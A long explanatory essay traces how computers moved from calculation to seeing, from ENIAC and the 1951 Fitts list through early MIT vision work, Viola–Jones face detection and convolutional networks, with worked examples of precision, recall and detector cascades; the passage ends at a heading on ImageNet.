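# How machines came to parse images, and what their early errors mean for dividing tasks between people and computers

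## Which tasks were given to computers, and which to people, before machines could see?

Function allocation is the decision about which parts of a job to give to people and which to machines. Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, for instance by reading printed text or finding faces. Their histories are connected. For about half a century after the first electronic computers, machines calculated far better than people but saw far worse, and designers divided work accordingly. In the 2000s and 2010s, machines took over much of the reading, finding and labelling of things in images. They made many mistakes, often different from the ones people make, and those mistakes are evidence for anyone now deciding whether to give a task to a machine, a person or both.

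Before machines could see, there was little doubt that visual tasks should go to people. Engineers and psychologists of the 1940s and 1950s explained why in some detail.

### Calculation without eyes

"Computer" was originally a job title. During the Second World War the US Army needed about 200 trained human computers to complete its firing tables, without which a new gun could not go into use. To speed up the arithmetic, the Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, a 30-ton machine with some 18,000 vacuum tubes. The War Department (1946) told the press that ENIAC could do an addition in 1/5000 of a second and a multiplication by a ten-digit number in 1/360 of a second. Its first problem would have taken trained people 100 man-years. ENIAC's work on it took two weeks, including only two hours of electronic computing. The rest of the time was spent reviewing the results and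 the details of operation.

*The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) compares three ways of calculating the path of a shell that spends 60 seconds in the air. A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours, an analogue calculating machine needed 15 minutes, and ENIAC needed 30 seconds, half the shell's flight time.

ENIAC was also exact. It represented numbers by the presence or absence of electrical pulses, not by the size of a voltage, so a slightly worn component did not change the answer. When the machine was working, the same calculation always gave the same result, though Weik describes long stoppages and short error-free periods in its first years. ENIAC could also compare two numbers and choose between two courses of calculation accordingly, an operation used to build programs that sort lists.

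The computer's work started from numbers that a person had prepared. The War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946) describes how a scientist first expressed the problem as equations, then broke the equations down into additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions, square roots and transfers between units. Operators then set switches, connected the units and supplied the data on punched cards. ENIAC received information only through those cards and switches, so if a problem involved something that had to be seen, a person looked at it and wrote down a number.

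Getting a picture into a computer took another decade. In 1957 Russell Kirsch and colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards built a rotating-drum scanner that fed photographs into the bureau's own computer. According to NIST, as the bureau is now known, the first was a head-and-shoulders shot of Kirsch's three-month-old son, 176 pixels on a side, or 30,976 pixels in all. ENIAC's working memory held twenty ten-digit numbers, and even at one black-or-white value per pixel the photograph would have needed nearly fifty times as much room. Memory was the lesser obstacle, since engineers could build more of it. The greater one was getting the computer to recognize what the photograph showed. The computer held the photograph as a grid of values on which a program could do arithmetic, and none of those values was labelled "baby".

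### The list of 1951

The best-known statement of how to divide tasks between people and machines comes from air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board wanted a long-range plan for research on the people in its future control system, and ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote one. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) reasoned that planners must decide what people and machines should each do before deciding what equipment to build. They sketched four possible systems, ranging from full automation, through automation with a human monitor, to human controllers assisted by better displays and computers. To choose among them, they needed to know what people and machines were each good at, and they summarized their answer in eleven statements that later writers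 call the Fitts list.

They judged that people surpassed the machines of the day in the ability to

- detect very small amounts of light or sound;
- perceive patterns of light or sound;
- improvise, and change procedure as needed;
- store a great deal of information for a long time and recall the relevant part at the right moment;
- reason inductively, from particular cases to a general principle;
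- exercise judgement.

Machines surpassed people in the ability to

- respond quickly to a control signal and apply great force smoothly and precisely;
- perform repetitive, routine tasks;
- store information briefly and then erase it completely;
- reason deductively, which includes computation;
- do many different things at once.

Two quite different entries on the human side concern seeing, and the first is about sensitivity. The eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, or a wire a sixteenth of an inch thick against clear sky at a quarter of a mile. Psychologists had measured this sensitivity carefully, and Fitts and colleagues noted that instruments already had an advantage, because designers could make them respond to wavelengths the eye cannot register.

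The second entry, perceiving patterns, matters most for the later history of computer vision. The psychologists' example was a person's own car. The light, the viewing angle and the amount of dust vary, so the energy reaching the owner's eye is never the same twice, yet the owner easily tells the car from others. Psychologists call this stimulus generalisation, in which a response learned from some examples carries over to others that differ from them physically. People also generalise about abstract qualities such as triangularity, even though triangles come in endless shapes. The psychologists observed that engineers had not produced an instrument this versatile.

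Computation was given to computers because a machine could work through all the deductions that follow from a set of rules, discard the invalid ones and act on the rest, faster and with fewer errors than a person. But people had to supply the rules, and nobody could write down the rule by which an owner recognises a car, so recognising things was left to people.

The evidence was uneven. The 1951 report describes some of its information as fairly complete and some of its statements as little better than informed opinion. The claim about patterns rests on an obvious human ability and the lack of any machine that shared it, which is much weaker ground than a proof that no such machine is possible. The report accordingly makes each comparison with "present-day" machines and warns that nobody could foresee what engineers might build. Researchers have since criticised the list as a method for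 designing systems, but it is hard to fault as a description of 1951.

Fitts and colleagues also concluded that people are poor monitors, because during long stretches of inactivity they become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. They therefore reversed the usual proposal that people should monitor automatic equipment, and suggested that machines should monitor people and prevent dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. A good deal of visual work consists of waiting for something rare to appear. People can see well enough to do this work but struggle to stay attentive, and in 1951 no machine could do it instead.

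Within a few years the US Air Force was running a system with much the same division. SAGE was a network of air-defence centres, each with more than a hundred officers and airmen and a computer of almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. Everett, Zraket and Bennington described the system in *Sage*, a 1957 computer conference paper. Radar stations sent their data down telephone lines already coded as digits, so the computer could follow aircraft, calculate their positions and velocities, and guide weapons. Staff first had to transcribe some voice telephone and teletype reports onto punched cards. People decided what an aircraft was and whether to commit weapons against it. Operators could also recognise certain patterns, the engineers wrote, "more rapidly and meaningfully than any of our present computers". They entered what they knew by keyboard or, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE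 Defense*, used a light gun to assign an identification number to an aircraft on the screen.

### Licklider's working day

Fitts and colleagues compared abilities one at a time. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) was more interested in how a person and a computer might work on the same problem together, minute by minute. He came to this question by recording how he spent his own working time.

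In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to record what he actually did during the hours he thought of as work. He had looked for an existing time-and-motion study of scientific thinking and found none. He reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had used the same measure of speech-to-noise ratio, so he spent several hours converting their figures into a common form. He then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He also spent hours plotting graphs, and once they were plotted, he saw the relation immediately.

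The log is thin evidence. Licklider was both its only subject and its observer, and he cut the record-keeping short because it was becoming his main activity. He admitted that the sampling was inadequate and hoped that his habits were not typical, so the 85% does not measure scientific work in general. The log does show that his time went to searching, calculating, plotting and converting, all work for which computers were plainly suited. The work left to a person, looking at a result and seeing what it meant, took only seconds in both examples.

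Licklider therefore gave people the tasks of setting goals, forming hypotheses, choosing criteria and judging results. People would also handle very improbable situations, which are individually rare but whose combined probability, he noted, is often too large to neglect. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. It could also make elementary evaluations where there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis. In recognising patterns, the computer would do as much as it profitably could but would have "a clearly secondary status".

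Licklider had little reason to expect more from the equipment of 1960. The best way for people and most computers to communicate was an electric typewriter. He hoped for a display on which an engineer could sketch a graph and have the computer read the handwriting, perhaps only if the engineer wrote in clear block capitals.

He did not think the arrangement would be permanent. Programs already rivalled people at recognising patterns in restricted areas, and he was willing to concede that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most things. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do thinking of military significance by about 1980. That would leave perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though he wrote that "the 15 may be 10 or 500", and for vision it turned out to be several decades.

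In particle physics, people searched photographs for particle tracks, and computers came to handle the geometry. A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave visible trails. The large one that started up in 1965 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produced more than 40 million photographs in 12 years. "Scanners" did most of the work of finding the interesting ones. The job had begun in the 1950s, according to the Weizmann Institute's *The Scanners’ Story*. Scanners at CERN sat in the dark and searched projected film for tracks that met the physicists' criteria, working four-hour shifts because the task strained their eyes. At first they noted the positions with pencil and paper. Later, their measuring equipment sent data to a computer, which reconstructed the event and sent back a message if another measurement was needed.

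One of the scanners, Madeleine Znoy, once got through 750 images in a shift, about one every 19 seconds. The physicists thought this impossible and assumed she had missed some interesting events, but she had not.

### Counting the mistakes

The physicists' suspicion concerned one kind of error, and discussing the rest of this history requires names for the different kinds. Fitts and colleagues had left open how to measure human performance so that it can be meaningfully compared with a particular machine's. For images, the usual measures work equally well for people and machines.

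They depend on the task. *Classification* assigns a label to a whole image, such as "dog". *Detection* finds whether and where a thing, such as a face, appears in an image. A detector can report a face that is not there, which is a *false positive*, or miss a face that is there, which is a *false negative*. Two ratios summarise how often it does each:

- *Recall* is the share of the things present that the system finds: correct finds ÷ (correct finds + false negatives).
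- *Precision* is the share of the system's reports that are correct: correct finds ÷ (correct finds + false positives).

For example, a face detector might search 10,000 images, of which 100 contain one face each. It finds 90 of the 100 faces, so its recall is 90%. It also gives a false alarm on 2% of the 9,900 images without a face, which is 198 images. Despite this low false-alarm rate, only 90 of its 288 reports are correct, so its precision is 31%.

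The cause is the rarity of faces. Two per cent of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a very small one. If half of the 10,000 images contained a face, the same detector would find 4,500 of them and raise 100 false alarms, and its precision would be 98%. In general, if a share *p* of the images contains the target, *r* is the recall and *f* is the rate of false alarms on the other images, then

precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

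Precision therefore depends on both the detector and the images it is tested on. A system tested on a collection full of faces and then used where faces are scarce will produce far more false alarms per correct find than it did in the test, even if it is just as good at telling faces from other things.

Overall accuracy, the share of all images the system gets right, hides the problem. In the first example, the detector is right on 9,792 of 10,000 images, or about 98%. A detector that never reported anything would be right on 9,900, or 99%, but its recall would be zero.

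Most detectors do not simply answer yes or no. They give each candidate a score, and the designer chooses a *threshold*, the score above which the system reports a find. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. With invented but plausible figures for the same 10,000 images:

| Threshold | Faces found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 20 | 70% | 78% |
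| Middle (the example above) | 90 | 198 | 90% | 31% |
| Low | 98 | 594 | 98% | 14% |

Which of the three rows is best depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm does, and on who deals with the reports afterwards. Checking the 288 reports in the middle row is far less work for a person than looking through 10,000 images, and a careful checker can throw out the 198 false alarms. But the checker never sees the images with the ten missed faces, so can't correct those errors.

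Misses are harder to count for the same reason. A false alarm appears in the list of reports, where anyone can inspect it, while a missed face or particle track leaves no entry. Nobody could learn Znoy's recall from her own results, because somebody had to take another look at the film to know what was on it.

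## Why was seeing harder for a machine than calculating?

Fifteen years after Fitts and colleagues assigned the perception of patterns to people, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to assign part of that task to a computer. In his memo *The Summer Vision Project*, the mathematician Seymour Papert (1966) proposed that the group's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". He set three goals.

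- **Separating figure from ground.** The programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos".
- **Describing regions.** For each region they would record such things as size, surface, outline and neighbours. A cylinder, for instance, might have one smooth convex face and a second face with two parallel straight sides and two curved ones.
- **Naming objects.** The programs would match these descriptions against a vocabulary of known objects.

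Papert expected the first two goals to be inseparable in practice, because a program can't find where an object ends without analysing its shape and surface.

The July target was a scene of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background, with each face a single colour or texture. In August the group would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

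The project later became a joke about overconfidence. In the version in the xkcd web comic *Tasks*, Marvin Minsky, who ran the group with Papert, gave a couple of undergraduates the summer to make a computer identify objects through a camera, and expected them to finish. Other versions have a single student. Papert's memo, however, divides the work into ten parts and names eleven people. One of them was Leslie Lamport, later a prominent computer scientist. In a note on *Summer Vision Programs*, his write-up of the work, he recalls a summer of programming in Lisp.

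Minsky gave his own account to a class that included the computer scientist Matthew Turk. In *50 years of computer vision*, Turk (2016) recalls Minsky saying that the memo described one early project, not the whole of vision, and that the group put an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, in charge for a fresh perspective. Minsky had an obvious interest in looking less naive, but the memo supports him on scope and staffing. Its timetable is harder to defend, since it allowed about two months to get from plain bricks to cups.

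### What the group had built by 1973

By the spring of 1968 the group could demonstrate a computer with a camera and a mechanical arm. According to Technology Review's *Real-World Machines* (1968), the computer located blocks on a table, worked out their sizes, and stacked them into a tower or sorted them into piles without step-by-step instructions.

Adolfo Guzmán's program SEE separated the objects in a line drawing by examining the corners. Where three lines met in a Y, the three faces around the corner probably belonged to one object, so SEE linked them. At an arrow-shaped corner, it linked two faces. A T-shaped corner usually meant that one object's edge had disappeared behind another object, so SEE treated it as evidence against a link. SEE then grouped faces with enough links between them into one object. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) gives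 an example in which SEE correctly grouped 13 regions, bounded by 40 line segments, into four blocks. Patrick Winston's program could then identify bricks and wedges, and learn from a few examples what counted as an arch.

So the group had met all three of Papert's goals, but only for toy blocks. Minsky and Papert (1970) told their military funders in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* that the group's systems worked only in scenes that were "artificially and geometrically clean". The systems could not yet handle a desk littered with books, pens and telephones. Three years later, Minsky and Papert (1973) reported in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* that the vision system could handle only flat-faced objects with uniform surfaces, which excluded the balls and cylinders on the list for July 1966. But the system could separate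 blocks that partly hid one another, which went beyond the list.

The two men now wanted a machine that could find and replace a faulty diode on an unfamiliar circuit board when instructed in ordinary English. Of this and their other milestones, they wrote that they would be "surprised if any of them took as much as three years". It took decades to build machine vision that could cope with unfamiliar, cluttered scenes.

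The same laboratory had much more success with mathematics and chess. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) describes a program for symbolic mathematics that found an error in a 1958 table of integrals. A chess program that took about six months of one person's work had earned an official tournament rating of 1528, which was below average for a tournament player but respectable for an amateur. Vision and manipulation made up the largest part of the group's research. A shortage of talent or effort therefore can't explain why vision lagged.

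### From brightness to objects

Like Kirsch's photograph, a scene reached the MIT programs as a grid of numbers, which Lamport (1966) describes in *Summer Vision Programs* as a square array. Each number ENIAC received stood for something definite, such as a speed or an angle, but a number in a picture gives only the brightness at one point, which depends on the surface, the lamp, the viewing angle and the camera. Black print in direct sunlight sends more light to a camera than white paper in an ordinary room, so a programmer can't define "ink" as any value below a fixed level.

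Position causes trouble even in perfect lighting. Suppose a programmer stores the letter T as a grid of 20 pixels, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank paper, and tells the computer to report a T whenever all 20 values match.

```
Stored T       Same T, moved right     Letter I

1 1 1 0 0      0 1 1 1 0               0 1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0      0 0 1 0 0               0 1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0      0 0 1 0 0               0 1 0 0 0
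0 1 0 0 0      0 0 1 0 0               0 1 0 0 0
```

If the T moves one pixel to the right, eight of the 20 values change and the rule fails. If the programmer relaxes the rule enough to accept the moved T, it will also accept the letter I. The moved T matches the stored T on only 12 pixels, while the I matches it on 18.

Engineers' remedy was normalising, in which the program moves and scales each letter to a standard position and size before comparing it with the stored pattern. Minsky and Papert judged that this worked well enough for reasonably standard print. It often failed when two letters touched, because the program could not find where one ended. The comparison also gave ornaments as much weight as the essential strokes. Sometimes shape alone could not identify a letter, even in principle. A badly written character halfway between H and A is an H in the middle of "THE" and an A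 in the middle of "CAT", and only a reader who knows the words can tell which.

There are too many possible versions of an object's image to store them all. Ten horizontal positions, ten vertical positions, ten sizes, ten rotations and ten levels of light make 100,000 versions of one flat shape. A solid object has even more, because it also shows different faces as it turns, casts shadows on itself and stands in front of different backgrounds.

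The MIT group therefore looked for something more stable than raw brightness, and chose edges. A sudden change in brightness often marks the place where one surface ends and another begins. Minsky and Papert tested this on a very simple scene, three dull white cubes against a dark background, by plotting brightness along horizontal lines across the picture. The outer edges showed up clearly, but so did a shadow, a crack between two cubes, a spot of dirt, and the reflection of one cube in the top of another. Some real edges between two white faces gave only a faint signal. A program that reported every change would draw lines where no object ended, and one that ignored faint changes would miss parts of the cubes.

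Such errors mattered because most vision programs worked in stages, each of which treated the previous stage's output as correct. The programs cleaned up the picture, found edges, grouped the edges into objects and then identified the objects. A single missed edge could lead SEE to report one block where there were two. If an edge-finder gets each line right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every line right in a 40-line scene only about 45% of the time.

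A person looking at the cubes ignores the dirt because they know what a cube is, but the program needed the edges to find the cube. Minsky and Papert's solution was to let later stages request more information from earlier ones. For example, Arnold Griffith's line-finder seldom proposed a false line but often missed real ones, so it had high precision and low recall. A second program looked for regions with implausible shapes, picked out places where a line might be missing, and ran a more sensitive test there. This raised recall without searching the whole picture at high sensitivity.

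It also required someone to write down what a plausible shape was. Guzmán and Griffith could do this for blocks, but even those rules had many exceptions. SEE's rule for Y-shaped corners failed on inward-pointing corners, and the program often failed on neat brick walls. Nobody had comparable rules for a telephone or a crumpled shirt.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1970 Minsky and Papert at MIT remarked on how odd it was that programs did well by human standards on puzzles and games, yet hardly approached a small child's competence at anything that required an understanding of space, time or what people want. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known statement of the point in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to bring computers to an adult's level at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.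 This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to improve these abilities, which work mostly without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it, which is why it feels hard. On this view, recognising a face feels effortless because a large part of the brain does the work, so the effort a person feels is a poor guide to how much computation a task needs.

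This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. A test would take a broad sample of skills and compare estimates of how long each has been evolving with how hard engineers find it to reproduce. The usual examples aren't such a sample, because people picked them to illustrate the paradox. Telling light from dark is among the oldest abilities animals have, yet a cheap photocell can do it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and doesn't predict which will turn out to be hard.

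Another explanation doesn't depend on evolution. Mathematicians had spent centuries writing down the rules of algebra, so programmers could copy them, but nobody had written down the rules for recognising a cup. The results of the 1960s fit this explanation as well as they fit Moravec's.

### Rules that nobody can state

Economists built a theory of work on this second explanation. They took the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had pointed out in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules, and help them in nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal cheque, both of which most adults find easy.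 They claimed only that nobody could at present reduce the necessary visual processing to rules.

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules behind a driver's behaviour when turning left across oncoming traffic, because the driver responds to so many things at once.

The cheque example was already out of date, because by 1998 a commercial system was reading the amounts on several million cheques a day, including handwritten ones. Driving took longer to automate. In 2010 Google announced that its experimental cars had covered 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. But people still do most janitorial work, which the 2003 paper also classed as nonroutine.

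David Autor returned to the subject in 2014, calling it "Polanyi's paradox", and described two ways round it. One was to simplify the surroundings until a machine needed very little perception. Amazon's Kiva warehouse robots carried whole shelves across a specially prepared floor to people, who recognised and picked out the goods. The other was machine learning. According to an essay by the philosopher John Danaher for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Autor accepted that the technology had advanced quickly but doubted its long-term potential. He proved to be wrong, at least about image recognition.

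The forecasts assumed that a programmer must state the rules of a task before a computer can do it, and that people cannot state the rules by which they see. The second assumption still looks right, and the MIT group's years of patching rules for blocks are good evidence for it. The first was true only of programs that people write rule by rule. In learning from examples, people supply pictures with the right answers, and the computer adjusts many numbers until its answers match. The car owner in Fitts and colleagues' example can sort a thousand photographs into "my car" and "not my car" without knowing any rule, and a learning program can use the sorted photographs. If they were taken from many angles and in many kinds of weather, the program can learn which differences to ignore, so nobody has to list them.

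What the program learns is no easier to put into words than what the owner knows. It consists of numbers, often millions of them, and nobody can spot the case that will go wrong by reading them, as they could with SEE's rules for corners. Guzmán could look at an inward-pointing corner and work out why his program had made a false link. The designer of a learned system usually has to find its mistakes by testing it on more pictures, and may never test it on the kind it fails on.

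## How did machines learn to find faces and name objects?

Face detection was an early success for learning from examples, and cameras were doing it within a few years of the work described here. A program can treat the task as a series of yes-or-no decisions. It places a small square window over one corner of a picture, decides whether the window contains a face, then moves the window by a pixel or so and decides again. After covering the picture, it starts over with a larger window, because faces come in different sizes. A modest photograph has hundreds of thousands of these windows, and only a handful contain a face. A detector that wrongly accepted one window in a thousand would raise about 500 false alarms on a picture with 500,000 windows.

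In *Neural Network-Based Face Detection*, Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1998) used a neural network, a learning program built from many simple connected units, to decide whether each part of an image showed a face. Training examples of faces were easy to find, but useful non-faces were harder to choose because almost any picture is an example and nobody knows in advance which ones the network will mistake for faces. So they ran the partly trained network on photographs of scenery that contained no faces and added some of its false alarms to the training set as non-faces.

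A single network found 92.7% of the 507 faces in 130 test pictures but raised 1,768 false alarms, according to the 1996 version of *Neural Network-Based Face Detection*. The 1998 system that Rowley and colleagues preferred accepted a face only when two separately trained networks agreed on it. It found 86.2% of the faces with 23 false alarms, but took more than six minutes to search a picture of 320 by 240 pixels. A faster version took about seven seconds but missed more faces.

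### Rectangles and sums

Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, described a detector that was about as accurate as the best existing ones and could search 15 pictures a second on an ordinary desktop computer. Unless otherwise stated, the details below come from their longer account, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004).

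The detector works on windows of 24 by 24 greyscale pixels. Its measurements, called *features*, compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside the window. The simplest feature adds up the pixel values in one rectangle and subtracts the total for an adjacent rectangle of the same size. Others compare a central rectangle with the two on either side of it, or one diagonal pair of rectangles with the other.

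Adding up pixels is slow if the program does it afresh for every rectangle. Viola and Jones avoided this with an *integral image*, a second grid in which each entry is the sum of all the pixels above and to the left of that position, including the pixel itself. The program fills in the grid in one pass over the picture. A tiny invented example has three rows of four pixels:

```
Brightness        Integral image

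2  1  3  0        2   3   6   6
1  4  2  1        3   8  13  14
0  5  1  2        3  13  19  22
```

Suppose the program needs the total for the rectangle containing 4, 2, 5 and 1. It looks up the integral image at the rectangle's bottom right corner and gets 19, which covers the rectangle plus everything above and to the left. It subtracts 6 for the pixels above and 3 for the pixels to the left. Both totals include the top left pixel, so it adds 2 back and gets 12.

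Four look-ups are enough for a rectangle of any size, so a feature takes no longer to compute on a face that fills the picture than on one 24 pixels wide. The detector can therefore search for larger faces by enlarging its features. Most earlier detectors shrank the picture instead. Viola and Jones estimated that just making the dozen shrunken copies would take about 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.067 seconds for their entire search.

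### Choosing the features

A 24-by-24 window can contain about 160,000 different rectangle features, far too many to compute for every window. Viola and Jones selected the useful ones with a variant of AdaBoost, a *boosting* algorithm, which combines many weak rules into a strong one. Each weak rule compares one feature with a threshold, for instance "call it a face if the upper rectangle is darker than the lower one by at least this much".

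1. Give every training example, face or non-face, a weight.
2. For each feature, find the threshold that separates faces from non-faces with the smallest weighted error, and keep the best feature of all. Call its error *ε*.
3. Multiply the weight of every example that this rule got right by *ε* ÷ (1 − *ε*). The examples it got wrong now count for more.
4. Repeat from step 2 until there are enough rules.
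5. Let the rules vote, each with a weight of ln((1 − *ε*) ÷ *ε*).

A rule with an error of 20% gets a vote of about 1.39, one with an error of 40% gets about 0.41, and one that is wrong half the time gets none. In the face detector, the first features had errors between 10% and 30%. Later features, chosen to handle the examples the earlier ones got wrong, had errors between 40% and 50%.

The first feature AdaBoost picked compares the band across the eyes with the band across the upper cheeks, since the eyes are usually darker. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. Viola and Jones supplied the possible rectangles and 4,916 faces from the web that people had boxed by hand. The algorithm learned which comparisons separated the faces from everything else, without anyone programming either rule.

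With 200 features, the detector found 95% of faces and wrongly accepted one non-face window in 14,084, or about 35 false alarms on a picture with 500,000 windows. Viola and Jones wanted a rate closer to one in a million. They could have added more features, but each one would have slowed a detector that already took 0.7 seconds per picture.

### The cascade

They solved this by arranging a series of classifiers in a *cascade*, which spent less effort on windows that were easy to reject. Most windows contain sky, wall or shirt, and a very crude test can rule out many of them. The first classifier used only two features. A window is rejected as soon as it fails a stage, and it counts as a face only if it passes them all.

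Suppose there are ten stages, and each one keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and passes 30% of the non-faces. The share of faces that survives is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The share of non-faces that survives is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. For a picture with 500,000 windows:

| Stages passed | Faces kept | Non-face windows left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 500,000 |
| 1 | 99% | 150,000 |
| 2 | 98% | 45,000 |
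| 5 | 95% | 1,215 |
| 10 | 90% | 3 |

So the detector still raises about three false alarms on the picture, even though it rejects all but 0.0006% of the non-faces. Each stage's rate refers only to the windows that reach that stage, so multiplying the rates doesn't assume that the stages make independent errors. But this also makes the rates harder to achieve, because by the fifth stage the only non-faces left have already passed four tests for looking like a face.

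The same table shows the saving in time. All 500,000 windows go through the first stage, 150,000 go through the second, and so on, for a total of about 714,000 tests over ten stages, or 1.4 per window. The real detector had 38 stages and 6,060 features, but on a large test set it computed an average of only eight features per window. Viola and Jones's *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* reports an average of fewer than two stages per window.

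Misses are much more serious than false alarms in the early stages, because a later stage can reject a false alarm but never receives a face that an earlier stage has rejected. If each of the ten stages kept 95% of faces, a respectable rate for a single classifier, the cascade would keep only 60%. Ordinary AdaBoost minimises errors without distinguishing misses from false alarms, so Viola and Jones lowered each stage's threshold until it missed almost no faces, and accepted the extra false alarms. They set the first stage to keep close to 100% of faces while passing about half of non-faces.

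Viola and Jones trained later stages of their detector on the mistakes of earlier ones, much as Rowley and colleagues had done. To collect non-faces for a new stage, they ran the unfinished cascade over thousands of pictures without faces, containing about 350 million windows, and kept up to 6,000 of its false alarms. Training took weeks on one computer.

### How well it worked

Viola and Jones tested the detector on the same 130 pictures and 507 faces as Rowley and colleagues. By moving the threshold, they could compare the two at equal numbers of false alarms:

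| False alarms in 130 pictures | Recall, Viola and Jones | Recall, Rowley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 83.2% |
| 31 | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 95 | 92.9% | 89.2% |
| 167 | 93.9% | 90.1% |
| 422 | 94.1% | 89.9% |

The Viola–Jones detector was better than the older one unless a user could tolerate almost no false alarms. The older detector's figures come from several versions, so they don't describe any one system's performance. At 95 false alarms, the Viola–Jones detector found about 471 faces, a precision of 83%. Allowing 422 false alarms instead of 167 let it find only one more face.

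The big difference was speed. Viola and Jones measured their detector as roughly 15 times faster than the fastest version of Rowley's, and about 600 times faster than another detector that found slightly more faces. However, they measured speed and accuracy at different settings. In the 2001 paper's accuracy test, the detector examined about 578,000 windows per picture. The speed test used coarser steps, which would have cut this to about 145,000, and Viola and Jones reported that this reduced accuracy only slightly.

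They also noted where the detector failed, but didn't count the failures. It became unreliable when a head tilted more than about 15 degrees or turned more than about 45 degrees towards profile, because they had trained it on upright faces looking at the camera. It sometimes failed when strong light from behind left the face dark. It usually missed a face whose eyes were covered but found one whose mouth was covered, which fits its first two features, since both depend on the eyes. Rowley's network also relied on the eyes, and it tended to miss people whose glasses reflected light into the camera.

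### Learning the features as well

AdaBoost chose which rectangles to use, but Viola and Jones had already decided that rectangles were worth measuring. That decision worked for faces seen from the front, which have much the same pattern of light and dark. What to measure is less obvious when a program has to recognise dogs, teapots and container ships. A *convolutional neural network* learns what to measure as well as how to combine the measurements.

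A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. In a convolutional layer, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain, every unit applies the same small filter to a different part of the input. This helps with the earlier problem of the letter T that moved one pixel to the right. Take a filter of six weights:

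```
 1   1   1
-1   1  -1
```

The program lays the grid of weights over a patch three pixels wide and two high, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it and adds up the results. The total is 4 where the bar of the stored T meets the stem. The T shifted one pixel to the right also gives 4, one position further along. On the letter I, the total never exceeds 2. A *pooling* step, which keeps only the largest total in each neighbourhood, then gives 4 for both Ts and 2 for the I.

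A layer has many filters, and their totals form the input to the next layer. Filters in the first layer usually come to respond to edges and patches of colour. Later filters respond to combinations of those, such as textures or corners, and eventually to parts of objects. The last layers turn these responses into a probability for each label.

A person wrote the filter above, but in a real network nobody does. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. The program then takes a labelled photograph, say of a dog, and checks what probability *p* the network gives to "dog". A common measure of the error is −ln *p*, which is 2.3 if the network gives the right label 10% and 0.1 if it gives 90%. The network is a differentiable function, which means that calculus can determine how the error would change if any one weight rose slightly. A procedure called *backpropagation* calculates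 this for all the weights, working from the last layer to the first. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in weight).

Over many passes through a large collection of labelled photographs, training adjusts a convolutional network's weights to reduce its labelling errors. The network ends up with edge filters because they help reduce those errors, whereas the MIT group had chosen edges by thinking about blocks.

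The commercial cheque reader of 1998 already contained a convolutional network, so none of this was new in 2012. But according to *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), the early networks handled handwritten digits but did poorly on images in general, and the hardware of the early 2000s kept them small.

A larger network needs more examples because, with enough weights, it can memorise its training pictures and label them perfectly but fail on new ones, a problem called *overfitting*. A collection that covers a thousand kinds of object, each at many angles and in many surroundings, also has to be far larger than a collection of digits, which come in only ten kinds and are all dark strokes on a light background.

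Training on one also takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Most of it repeats the same multiplications and additions at thousands of places in the picture, and each place can be calculated without waiting for the others. Graphics processors suit this work well because they were built to calculate many pixels of a video game at the same time.

### ImageNet and its contest

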